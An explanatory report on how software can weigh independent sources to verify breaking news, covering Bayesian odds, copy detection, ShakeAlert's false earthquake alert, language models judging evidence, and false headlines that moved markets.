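A signal can pass all these checks and still be false, because the person who sent it may be lying or mistaken. Newsrooms guard against this by looking for a second source. Software can do the same, but it needs a rule for how much each new source should raise the probability that a report is true.

The standard rule comes from Bayes' theorem and is easiest to apply with odds. Suppose that for every true report of a certain kind of explosion, 100 false ones circulate, so the prior odds are 1 to 100. Each source then has a likelihood ratio: the probability that it would carry the report if the explosion had happened, divided by the probability that it would carry the same report if nothing had exploded. A source that picks up 60 percent of the true reports and 3 percent of the false ones has a likelihood ratio of 20. The system multiplies:

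odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio of source 1 × likelihood ratio of source 2 × ...

To turn odds into a probability, it divides the odds by one plus the odds.

| Evidence | Odds of truth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No source yet | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| One source | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Two independent sources | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three independent sources | 80 to 1 | 99% |
| One source and two copies of it | 1 to 5 | 17% |

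Multiplying the sources' likelihood ratios is valid only if the sources are independent, meaning one source's report does not itself make the others more likely to report the same thing. An independent confirmation is a second report that would not exist if the first were false. A copy would exist whether the first report was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not change the odds.

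Even occasional copying makes a second report much weaker as confirmation. Suppose the second source usually checks for itself but republishes the first source's story one time in ten. It will carry 64 percent of the true stories that the first source has run, barely more than before, but also nearly 13 percent of the false ones, up from 3. Its likelihood ratio drops from 20 to about 5, and the probability that a story is true when both sources report it falls from 80 percent to about 50. If the second source republishes half the time, that probability is only about 24 percent.

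A source's silence is also evidence. The source in the example ignores 40 percent of true reports and 97 percent of false ones, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. If two such sources report an explosion and a third has had time to do so but hasn't, the probability that the explosion happened falls from 80 percent to about 62 percent. Silence in the first minute means almost nothing, because most sources would not yet have reported even a real explosion.

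### Five seismometers and a shared fault

Sources can also agree on something false without copying each other, if the same problem affects several of them. On the morning of December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The alert set off phones as far away as San Francisco.

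ShakeAlert sends warnings without human review but requires confirmation. Its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that at least four sensors, spaced about 20 kilometres apart, must detect shaking. Spacing them out is a sensible way to keep the detections independent, since a passing truck can shake one seismometer but not another 20 kilometres away.

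The explanation changed within about a week. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* reported that, on the day of the alert, officials thought at least four stations had detected real ground motion, though they did not know its cause. About a week later, in The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025), the director of Nevada's seismology laboratory said that a faulty power system at one station had played a role. A scientist at Berkeley, which helps run ShakeAlert, added that the station had caused data transmission problems and that the system should have discarded the bad data.

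The fullest account is USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a January 13 statement that describes its analysis as preliminary. Five seismometers had sent data that looked like an earthquake. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the data-processing centres malfunctioned. The fourth was broken, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise.

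So the five readings had only three causes. If the software had counted the three stations with the communications fault as one, the total would have been below its own minimum of four. The distance between stations kept a single truck from triggering several of them, but it didn't protect against a fault in a data link they shared.

In a hypothetical group of five stations, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false reading at a given moment. If the stations fail independently, all five will be wrong together once in a million billion moments. If three of them always fail together, all five will be wrong once in a billion moments, which is a million times as often.

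Counting each data link once would delay warnings in remote areas where several stations depend on the same link, because the software would have to wait for shaking to reach more distant stations. An earthquake warning is useful for only a few seconds. The software would lose less time by looking for the fault itself, for instance by checking whether stations on one link started sending strange data at the same instant. It can also count the working stations nearby that recorded nothing, because a magnitude 5.9 earthquake would soon shake all of them.

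After the false alert, ShakeAlert temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations. Five members of Congress (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025) wrote to USGS asking why several stations had reported shaking and whether it was considering further checks. In January USGS acknowledged that its safeguards had been insufficient. It was still working on changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers.

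In March 2026 the agency's automated detection system listed several more nonexistent earthquakes in Northern California, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8. No phone alarms went off this time. SFist's *Another technical glitch caused false earthquake alerts to go out* (2026) gave no confirmed cause, so it is unclear whether the two failures are related.

ShakeAlert's record is otherwise very good. The team behind MyShake, a phone app that delivers the warnings, has counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and KQED reported that the December warning was the first completely false one. Requiring four sensors evidently works well against malfunctions that affect one station at a time.

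The false warning then went out through the government's emergency alert system, MyShake and phones' own operating systems, and at least one television station, KTVU, reported the earthquake as news. A program monitoring all of these could have counted four confirmations, all from the same five seismometers.

### How much of the news is copied

Copying is a normal part of the news business. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English-language articles from 6,877 outlets and found that 18.9 percent had a near-copy at another outlet. Their program broke each article into overlapping sequences of five words and linked two articles if they shared at least 60 percent of their sequences. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the archive and would have missed many near-copies.

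The researchers then classified 150 of the linked pairs. In 52 pairs both outlets had run the same agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 one had licensed the other's material. Eight pairs reproduced the same press release and one came from an aggregator. In the remaining 27, the program had mistakenly matched standard text such as login pages. Deleting lines that recur across many articles removed nearly all of these errors.

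Text matching is quick and works well on reprints. When the researchers cut the agency credit, the first line and the last 30 percent of each article, as a client newspaper might, the program still linked 92 percent of the articles to the originals. But when language models reworded the same articles, the program linked none of them.

Their second test compares facts instead of wording. It lists the names, places, dates, numbers and quotations in the later report and calculates what share is missing from the earlier one. If the share is below 40 percent, the program treats the later report as a copy. The idea is that a reporter who has done separate work will usually find another witness or a new figure. The test caught 91 percent of the rewrites by one model and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports.

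The test did much worse on ordinary journalism. When two articles drew on the same source, such as an agency story or a press release, it recognised this only 17 percent of the time, because journalists tend to add names and figures of their own. An article can therefore contain plenty of new detail and still depend entirely on one police statement for its central claim.

The test also works poorly in the first minutes of an event. An eyewitness post such as "huge explosion at the harbour" may contain a single place name. Two people who saw the same explosion would both mention the harbour, and the program would treat the second post as a copy of the first. For short posts, a designer can learn more from links, reposts and timestamps, and from checking whether the picture is new.

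Known relationships between publishers help trace longer reports to their origins. A system can store each outlet's owner and the agencies it subscribes to, look for credits such as "AP" in the text, and assign each report an origin. It then counts origins instead of articles. If it cannot identify a report's origin, the cautious choice is to treat the report as a copy of the earliest one. This rule will delay some true alerts, but the lookup itself takes almost no time.

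### Learning which sources to trust

The odds formula requires an estimated likelihood ratio for each source. If the system has a record of which past reports were true, it can estimate the ratio by counting. Often it has no such record, and statisticians have worked for decades on how to estimate the ratio without one.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with patient records, where observers may record different answers and nobody knows which is correct. Their method starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority view, and calculates how often each observer disagrees with it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to observers with fewer apparent errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

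Dawid and Skene's method works when the observers make their mistakes independently. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, simulated 13 independent sources whose accuracy ranged from 30 to 92 percent. The method answered 99.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 97.8 percent for a simple majority vote.

The results reversed with real AI systems that shared a common origin. Berti-Equille gave multiple-choice exam questions to 13 AI agents, six of them built on the same weak language model. A majority vote was right 62 percent of the time, and Dawid and Skene's method only 50 percent. The six related agents often agreed with each other, so the method rated them as the most reliable and gave them even more weight. Its answers matched the six agents' most common answer on almost 99 percent of questions, and that answer was right only 47 percent of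 the time. Newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency could mislead the method in the same way.

Sources of breaking news often have short track records. A common way to handle this is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each source's record. An account with three true reports out of three then gets an estimated reliability of 4 out of 5, or 80 percent, while an agency with 300 out of 300 gets 99.7 percent. These estimates are sensible, but a witness to an explosion has usually never reported news before, so their estimate is 50 percent, which is just the starting assumption.

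Checking a modest number of cases may help more than sophisticated inference. On three of Berti-Equille's four tests, using 20 questions with known answers to pick the best agent beat every method of combining answers. News differs from these tests because sources choose what to report, and the best one may have nothing on a given event. It is still practical for an editor at a news service to look up how its last 20 alerts from each major source turned out.

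### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Two good sources will often agree because both are right, so agreement alone cannot reveal copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), a paper on combining databases, addressed this problem early, arguing that systems had to detect dependence between sources instead of assuming there was none. In *Data Fusion* (2015), a later account of the method, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava explain that shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared truths, because a fact has one correct version and many possible wrong ones.

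Their example has five databases that list the employers of five researchers. The first is entirely correct. The third has three errors, the fourth copies all of it, and the fifth copies most of it. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong because it counts the third database's errors three times. The copying can be recognized because the same wrong employers appear in all three databases.

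The method turns this into probabilities. Let A₁ and A₂ be the accuracy of two sources, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of its entries that a copier copies. Then the probability that both give the same wrong answer is:

if independent: (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n

if the second copies the first: c(1 − A₁) + (1 − c)(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n

Suppose two sources are each 90 percent accurate, there are five equally likely wrong answers, and a copier takes half its entries from the other source. Independent sources will make the same mistake 0.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.1 percent for a copier and its source. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds that one source copied the other by more than 25, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by less than 1.06.

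In the first minutes of a news event, this evidence is mostly missing. The basic method assumes that the facts stay the same and that sources overlap on many items. Two accounts reporting an explosion share only one claim, and nobody yet knows whether it is a mistake. The method is more useful on resolved events, which a news service could analyze every night to find which outlets repeat each other's errors, then use the results the next day. During an event, the service can look for shared oddities that it can recognize without knowing what happened, such as the same misspelled street name.

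The method is also weak when copiers are in the majority. If the software decides what is true partly by counting votes, a large group of copiers wins, and its shared errors are treated as correct answers instead of evidence of copying. Berti-Equille demonstrated this by adding agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Detection based on shared errors left accuracy at around 46 percent, while treating agents from the same base model as one vote kept it at about 86 percent. When the added agents hid their common origin, grouping them by how often they agreed still gave about 72 percent accuracy.

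However, reducing a related group to one vote is not always right. On the exam questions, it beat a majority vote in 98 percent of randomly chosen sets of agents in which the largest related group was less accurate than the rest. It lost in 84 percent of the sets in which the largest group was the most accurate. Berti-Equille found no way to tell the two situations apart without already knowing some of the answers.

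AI systems that verify news should assess the number of origins separately from the weight of each. Forty newspapers carrying one Reuters story should count as a single origin, but that origin can have a high likelihood ratio if Reuters' record on similar stories justifies it.

### Language models as judges of evidence

Instead of weighing sources and counting confirmations, a designer might give the reports to a language model and ask whether the event happened. Metales and colleagues tested this approach with false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on information from their training data. Breaking news is similar because the event is too recent to be in that data.

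Phi4, a small model that can run on a company's own computers, accepted 21 percent of the false claims after one report and 90 percent after three identical reports under different outlets' names. Llama 3.2, which is even smaller, went from 6 to 71 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 percent after one report, so copies had little room to raise its rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected by identical copies, but it accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently, and software can now reword a story easily.

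Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story had mixed results. It had little effect on the two small models and made Gemini 2.5 Pro too cautious. Gemini accepted a single report 64 percent of the time, and it should have treated three labelled copies the same way. With the note, it accepted no claims, true or false.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their estimates after seeing a source's claim. The size of the change was only weakly related to the source's popularity, and even more weakly to its reliability. Larger and newer models were better at moving toward true claims but no better at responding to reliability. The models followed their own reliability ratings considerably more closely than the sources' actual reliability, so much of the problem seems to be that they misjudge sources.

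*The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source to summarise and required them to ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the unreliable one still influenced 43 percent of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Removing copies with ordinary software before the model reads anything is safer. Metales and colleagues grouped reports that seemed to be copies and showed the model only the earliest from each group. They tested this with claims inserted into real articles and into versions of those articles that a language model had reworded. The share of reworded false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 67 to 14 percent, while its acceptance of true claims fell by about two percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by ten points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too.

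The best models available at the end of 2026 may handle sources better than the ones in these experiments, which are all older or smaller. But judging claims would be hard even with a perfect filter for copies. Phi4 accepted only about half of the true claims in the first place, so removing copies did not make it a good fact-checker.

### A reliable source and a true claim

A source's overall record can be a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true. A local television station might publish 1,000 stories a year, of which 990 are true. Most cover council meetings, weather and sport, but ten are early reports of shootings, and four of those are false. The station would be 99 percent accurate overall but only 60 percent accurate on early reports of shootings, the one subject that matters to an alert service.

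Liu and colleagues also learned from Reuters Tracer that celebrities and news organisations sometimes believe false rumours. Hackers can take over a trusted account. A system should therefore record each source's accuracy separately for different kinds of claim, and separate first reports from repeated ones. Each record will contain few cases, so the system can start with the source's general reliability and adjust its estimate as cases accumulate.

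It also helps to ask how the source could know. First-hand evidence comes from someone or something in direct contact with the event:

- A witness who saw or heard it. "I heard five bangs" is first-hand evidence of bangs but not of a shooting, and ten neighbours can all mistake the same fireworks for gunfire.
- An official with direct knowledge, such as the fire commander at the scene. A mayor's office that posts "we are aware of reports of an explosion" may have read the same rumour as everyone else.
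- An instrument, such as a seismometer, provided that it works and its data arrive intact.
- Original footage, meaning the first upload by the person who filmed it. It still needs the checks of date and place, and software can now generate convincing fakes.

Software can look for some of these differences in the wording. "I can see smoke from my window" describes a firsthand observation, while "hearing there's been an explosion" relays someone else's account. The SpaceX headline that Tracer sent to its clients in 2016, which began with "Awaiting verification", was also secondhand.

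Strong first-hand evidence can make a second source unnecessary. If a fire commander's statement has a likelihood ratio of 2,000, it alone raises the odds from 1:100 to 20:1, a probability of about 95 percent. A rule that always requires two sources would hold back that alert, along with alerts about every small fire that only the fire department reports. In the simulated news stream that Metales and colleagues built, half of the true claims had a single origin, and requiring two origins blocked all of those.

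### Manufactured repetition

Anyone who knows that a system counts mentions can create more of them. In the same simulation, each false claim came with ten copies, while most true claims appeared in only a few reports. A rule that accepted any claim once it had three reports accepted all the false claims and only a quarter of the true ones.

Counting origins instead of reports is better, but it gives an attacker a reason to send more copies. If the software recognises 92 percent of copies and its misses are random, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is:

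1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

An undetected copy counts as a second origin, so one miss is enough to satisfy a rule that requires two. In tests on real articles, the misses clustered on certain stories, so only about 10 percent of false claims with reworded copies got past the rule. When the researchers told the rewriting model to invent a few names and quotations for each copy, 45 percent got through.

Giving unknown accounts a low weight does not solve the problem either. Suppose each one has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Twenty of them, treated as independent, multiply the odds by about 3,300 and raise a claim's probability from 1 percent to 97 percent. To prevent this, the system can cap the combined likelihood ratio of all accounts without a track record. With a cap of 20, these accounts can raise the probability only to 17 percent, no matter how many report the claim.

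The ceiling will also hold back reports of real events that ordinary people post about first, which is when social media is most valuable. The system can raise the ceiling when there is evidence that is harder to fake in bulk, such as videos of the same smoke from different streets, or accounts that were posting from the area long before the event. Checking this evidence takes longer than counting posts, and a determined attacker can prepare some of it in advance.

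Separate accounts that agree on a lie beforehand are even harder to catch, because there is no copying to detect. In the tests on real articles, 99 percent of these coordinated claims satisfied the rule requiring two origins. For claims that could cause panic or move a market, a system can require at least one piece of evidence from outside the group making the claim, such as a dispatch call, a sensor reading or a statement from an official at the scene.

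## False headlines from trusted accounts and their effect on markets

Traders often act on a claim before anyone has found independent evidence for it, because market-moving news is most valuable in its first few seconds. Prices moved within minutes of four false reports. One came from a news agency's hacked account, one was a fake picture that spread through accounts with paid badges, one spread from social media to two respected newsrooms, and one appeared on a US cabinet secretary's real account. It is harder to establish how much of the trading was automated.

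### How trading programs read news

By 2013 Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters were selling news in a form that trading programs could read. In *Tweet Retreat*, Gandel (2013) described the basic method, in which software tags individual words, gives each a positive or negative score and adds up the scores. Irene Aldridge, a consultant on trading software, told the Press Herald that most programs that read news did little more than this and had no filter for planted rumours.

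*First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) examines RavenPack, a more refined service that gives each article on the Dow Jones wire two main scores, relevance and sentiment, both from 0 to 100. Relevance measures how important the article is to a company. A company that announces a purchase of its own shares gets 100, while a bank that advises on someone else's takeover gets about 20. A sentiment score of 50 is neutral. Clients receive both scores about 300 milliseconds after the article appears.

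Neither score estimates whether the article is true. That matters little on a professional newswire, where false stories are rare, but much more once a program also reads social media. StreamBase, a supplier of trading technology, began letting its clients add tweets to their programs in 2009. Brokers such as Robinhood now let customers connect AI agents that trade for them. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that such agents often acted on invented headlines. An earlier review of 15 academic designs found none that both verified a news item's source and compared the item with other outlets' reports.

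### The hacked Associated Press account

At 1:07:50 p.m. New York time on April 23, 2013, the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account posted "Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". There had been no explosions, and Obama was unhurt. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported Syria's president, said it had taken over the account, and the US Department of Justice later charged members of the group.

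The hacked Twitter account belonged to the Associated Press, one of the world's main news agencies. It had nearly 2 million followers, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*, and a check mark that Twitter then gave only to accounts whose identity it had verified. Users retweeted the false message about 4,000 times in less than a minute, but the retweets added no evidence that it was true. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) suggests that the agency's authority led investors to trust the tweet without verifying it.

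The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell from about 1,578 before the tweet to 1,563 by 1:10, as Wang, Kisling and Lam (2013) reported in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans*. This fall of less than 1 percent took about $136 billion off the companies' market value. The agency announced the hack at 1:12, and by about 1:13 stocks, bonds and oil were back near their earlier prices, according to the Associated Press (2013). The $136 billion was the drop in the value of all the shares at the latest price, so it greatly overstates actual losses, because only people who traded during those few minutes made or lost money.

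Jonathan Corpina, a trader on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, checked the story by phoning a client who worked two blocks from the White House. The client was looking at the building and saw nothing unusual. Software could have made a similar check by looking at the agency's newswire, which is separate from its Twitter account, or by looking for reports from the many other journalists who work at the White House.

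### The fake picture of the Pentagon

On the morning of May 22, 2023, a Facebook account that also posted about the QAnon conspiracy theory published a picture of smoke rising beside a large building, supposedly near the Pentagon. Nothing had exploded, and the picture was probably AI-generated. It soon spread on Twitter. The Los Angeles Times article *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* reported that the S&P 500 dipped about 0.3 percent just past 10 a.m. and quickly rebounded as people learned of the hoax.

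One of the accounts that shared the picture called itself Bloomberg Feed and had a blue check mark, but it had no connection with Bloomberg News. Hurst explains in *How a fake image of a Pentagon explosion shared on Twitter* that since the AP hack, Twitter had begun selling check marks without asking for evidence of identity. The badge looked much as it had in 2013. A program that had learned to trust accounts with check marks would therefore have started making mistakes without any change to its code, so designers need to retest such signals whenever a platform changes its rules.

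RT, a Russian state-controlled network with more than 3 million followers, also posted the picture. India's Republic TV then showed it on air and cited RT, according to GDN Online. Republic withdrew the story after RT deleted its post. By then, a claim from one Facebook account had appeared under the names of a financial news agency, a state broadcaster and a television network.

Several checks were available. Nick Waters, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, noticed that a fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers and that nobody else had posted pictures or described seeing the explosion. The lack of witnesses is the more useful clue for software, because image generators keep improving, but a real explosion beside a building where thousands of people work would still produce many pictures. The local police and fire departments both denied that anything had happened.

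The evidence that the picture moved the market is weaker than in the AP case. Dips of 0.3 percent are common, and the connection is inferred from the timing of the fall and rebound. No published trading records show who or what was selling.

### The tariff pause that Reuters took from CNBC

In early April 2025, stocks were unusually sensitive to news about the tariffs that President Trump had just imposed on many countries. On April 7, a false report that Trump was considering a pause caused a brief rally. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* gives mostly approximate times for these events.

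| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | On Fox News, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, is asked about a 90-day pause and answers only that the president will decide |
| 10:08 | Start of a ten-minute period in which US stock values swing by $2.4 trillion |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 1,100 followers, posts that Trump is considering a 90-day pause for all countries except China |
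| 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an account with more than 850,000 followers, posts the claim |
| After 10:13 | CNBC discusses the claim and shows it in a banner, and Reuters publishes a headline that cites CNBC |

The White House denied the report, and both newsrooms retracted it. CNBC told NPR that it had "aired unconfirmed information in a banner", and Reuters blamed its own headline on CNBC's. The report would have met a program's requirement for two trusted outlets, even though Reuters had only copied CNBC. The Reuters headline cited CNBC, which was enough to show that the two reports had one origin.

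The Walter Bloomberg account has no connection with Bloomberg News, but it often shares the agency's real headlines, so it would have had a good overall record. It had also shared the Pentagon hoax in 2023, so a system that kept a separate record for surprising first reports could have discounted the account.

The timeline makes it doubtful that Hammer Capital's post started the rally. Traders were already cheering about a minute after the post, before Walter Bloomberg had shared it. The $2.4 trillion swing is also measured from three minutes before Hammer Capital posted. Whoever runs Hammer Capital told reporters that the information came from "trading desks", so a rumour may have been circulating privately among traders, although the times are too approximate to prove it.

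The best check on the headline was the recording of the interview, in which Hassett did not say that Trump was considering a pause. A plausibility test would probably have missed the error, because a pause was quite likely. Two days later, Trump suspended many of the tariffs for 90 days and raised those on China. *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026) reports that the average stock gained about 8.3 percent that day. Anyone who scores a system's past alerts should judge each claim by whether it was true when it was published, or the false Hassett headline might count as an early success.

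### The energy secretary's post about Hormuz

By March 10, 2026, a war with Iran had halted most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. That day, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright's X account posted that the Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the strait, but no escort had taken place. An Energy Department spokesperson blamed an "incorrectly captioned" video clip (Roytburg, 2026, *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*).

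Nobody had hacked this account, and a cabinet secretary would normally count as a strong source. But the Navy does not report to the Energy Department, so Wright's post was at best second-hand. investingLive (2026) reported that the post was up for about 25 minutes, while Agence France-Presse (2026) wrote that it disappeared within minutes. According to investingLive, all the news services picked it up. Their headlines could accurately report what Wright had posted and still lead a trading program to treat the escort as real.

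Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026) put US crude at around $81 a barrel at 1:40 p.m. Eastern time, 14 percent below Monday's settlement, the official closing price. Roytburg reported a fall of as much as 19 percent and found that a fund tied to oil futures lost $84 million of its market value in ten minutes. Crude settled just above $83, down 12 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Oil drops 12% as uncertainty surrounds Strait of Hormuz tanker traffic* (2026).

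The post did not cause all of that fall. Bloomberg noted that prices were already dropping earlier in the session, after the Group of Seven countries asked for plans to release emergency oil stocks. Based on the Argus figures, Monday's settlement was about $94. If the 19 percent fall is measured from there, the low was about $76, and crude recovered about $7 of its $18 loss by the close. investingLive reported that the move after the post had mostly reversed, which is consistent with that partial recovery if much of the day's decline had other causes.

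A better source had contradicted the claim before Wright's account posted it. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told a Pentagon briefing that day that the military was only beginning to assess whether escorts were feasible. A program that compared the post with recent Pentagon statements could have held it for review. A conflict between two officials is a good reason to wait, even though the post might still have been true if a secret operation was under way during the briefing.

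Other denials were less useful. Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the claim a lie (Ward, Ali and colleagues, *US energy secretary deletes post about Navy escorting vessel*, 2026), but they would have had a motive to deny a real escort too. The White House press secretary had denied the claim by 3:01 p.m. in Washington, the timestamp on Bloomberg's *US Didn't Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026), but that was more than an hour after the price that Argus recorded. Wright later apologised and promised to approve the department's posts personally, according to NOTUS's *Chris Wright Says He'll Personally Review All DOE Communications*.

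### How much of the trading was automated

Trading firms keep their programs secret, so most claims about software's role are inferences from timing. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* makes this point about the AP case, which has the best evidence of the four cases.

Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel that the first high-frequency traders reacted to the AP tweet after about 15 seconds. Most trading programs respond within milliseconds, so Hunsader concluded that people had made the first trades and software then followed the falling prices. That inference is reasonable, but a program that waited for a surge of retweets before selling could also have taken 15 seconds.

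Thomson Reuters told the Press Herald that it left Twitter out of its machine-readable service because tweets contained too much noise. The tweet therefore could not have reached trading programs through that popular service, but firms could have used other suppliers or collected tweets themselves.

Traders told Wang and colleagues that stop-loss orders may have worsened the fall. These orders sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, whatever caused the drop, so they don't require software that can read the news.

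Trading records from Toronto give firmer evidence of what fast traders did. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) studied firms that leave standing offers to buy and sell. When bad news arrives, firms that still have offers to buy at the old price can lose money, because others rush to sell to them. The study estimated how fast each brokerage's clients were from its trading that morning. Right after the tweet, a faster brokerage had 11.55 fewer lots (usually 100 shares each) a second traded against its standing offers, after allowing for its earlier trading. Its clients had cancelled their old offers in time, leaving slower traders with more of the losses. In the next period, its clients posted offers at the new prices and traded 46.29 more lots a second.

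These results show that speed helped, but they don't show whether the fast programs were reacting to the tweet itself or only to falling prices elsewhere.

People traded too, although one fund's head of trading told Wang and colleagues, "No human believed the story." *Markets Sink Briefly on Fake AP Terror Tweet* (2013) describes traders on the floor of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange selling stock futures and buying government bond futures because of the tweet.

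There is less evidence about the role of trading software in the two latest cases. After the false tariff report, the clearest sign of trading was people cheering. Some trading programs receive Reuters headlines directly, but no public record shows which of those programs bought. A few weeks after the Hormuz post, an energy broker said in Transport Topics' *Oil Traders Fatigued by Wild Price Swings Pull Back Flows* that most people had cut their risk or left, leaving the oil market to "the algos competing on trading headlines". This was one broker's opinion of the later weeks, so it is weak evidence about trading on March 10.

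#### Would markets have reacted anyway?

Markets have always reacted to shocking news, and an attack on a president would be a good reason to sell. A fund manager told Wang and colleagues that, for years, rumours had moved prices until people could confirm or refute them. Others pointed out that damaging hoaxes were rare. Businessweek, as summarised by The Week, gave the example of a false report about Steve Jobs in 2011, which briefly lowered Apple's shares by only 1 percent.

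True announcements can cause equally abrupt moves. On March 23, 2026, Trump announced a delay to attacks on Iranian energy facilities, and US crude fell $7.60 in two minutes, according to S&P Global (2026). Trading had jumped about 15 minutes earlier, which led a US regulator to investigate whether someone knew in advance. Investigators can find it hard to tell why someone traded, even with access to market data, and Hedgeweek noted that algorithmic or headline-driven trading might explain the jump.

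It can also be rational to trade on a headline that is probably false. Let p be the probability that it is true. A trader expects to profit if:

p > loss if false / (gain if true + loss if false)

Suppose a headline reports an attack, and selling early would save 4 percent if the report is true and cost 1 percent if it is a hoax. Selling then pays whenever the probability that the report is true is above 20 percent. A news service that published every report above that threshold would soon lose its readers, but a trader who sold on those reports would make money on average. People can make this calculation too, so markets would still react to false headlines without trading software.

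Von Beschwitz and colleagues isolated the effect of software by using changes in RavenPack's scoring. RavenPack had improved its methods over time and applied the new ones to old articles, so the researchers could compare important articles that the old version had mistakenly rated as unimportant with similar articles that it had rated correctly. When the rating was correct, the share of the two-minute price reaction that came in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points higher, or about a tenth above the average share. This difference did not appear before RavenPack started selling the scores, so the articles themselves are unlikely to explain it.

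The effect was also stronger where RavenPack's scores had recently been more accurate, apparently because programs, or the people who adjust them, had learned to rely on the scores. Errors can therefore do more damage when they come from a feed with a good record.

Markets would react to false headlines from trusted accounts even without software, but the evidence from RavenPack and Toronto suggests that software makes the reaction faster and shifts losses to slower traders. The faster reaction leaves less time for anyone to check the headline before prices move.

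### How quickly prices recover

RavenPack also made the opposite mistake, rating unimportant articles as important. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found that prices overreacted to these articles and corrected after about 30 seconds. INSEAD Knowledge attributes the correction to human traders. In a later version of the study, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018) call the distortions small, and CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics* quotes their view that the market is "quite resilient" to such errors.

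These were errors about the importance of a real article, and anyone could correct them by reading it. A false report of an event takes longer to correct because someone has to find out what happened. After the AP tweet, that took about five minutes.

The old bankruptcy story about United Airlines that resurfaced in September 2008 had a much longer effect. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011), in *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?*, used the prices of other airlines, the wider market and crude oil to estimate what United's shares would have been worth without the story. The shares did not return to the estimated level until the seventh day. Shares in four other large US airlines, which the story did not concern, fell by 26 to 32 percent at their lowest and took about as long to recover.

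The researchers tested several explanations for the delay, including that month's financial crisis, and found no support for any of them. The case shows that a prompt correction may not undo the damage, though one case is not enough to establish how long such effects usually last.

### Safeguards for programs that act on alerts

A downstream system's own safeguards can protect it even if the publisher makes a mistake. The table lists judgements of how each safeguard would have worked in the four cases.

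| Safeguard | AP hack | Pentagon image | Tariff pause | Hormuz post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a second outlet | Probably | No | No | No |
| Wait for a second origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm with the place concerned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| Discount a lone post | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, at first |
| Limit the position | Smaller loss | Smaller loss | Smaller loss | Smaller loss |
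| Halt trading | No | No | No | Possibly |

Three of the false reports would have passed a rule that only counts how many outlets carry a story, because Republic TV had copied RT, Reuters had copied CNBC, and the news services that carried the Hormuz claim all relied on Wright's post. A falling price does not confirm a headline either, because the headline may have caused the fall. Hunsader suspected that programs had treated the AP tweet as a warning and then sold when others did. If he was right, those programs mistook a reaction to the tweet for confirmation of it.

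A fund that waits to confirm a true headline can lose most of the profit from it. The S&P 500 reached its low about two minutes after the false AP tweet, so a fund that waited that long in a real attack might have had to sell at a much lower price. Many funds would therefore reject a fixed wait. A rule that releases the trade as soon as a second independent source reports the event is easier to accept, since a real explosion at the White House would probably produce such a report within seconds.

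A headline can be confirmed by asking the organisation that would know first-hand. This was the White House in the first and third cases, the Pentagon or local emergency services in the second, and the Navy in the fourth. A program can monitor these organisations' official accounts and websites, and a person can phone them, but press offices may take an hour to respond.

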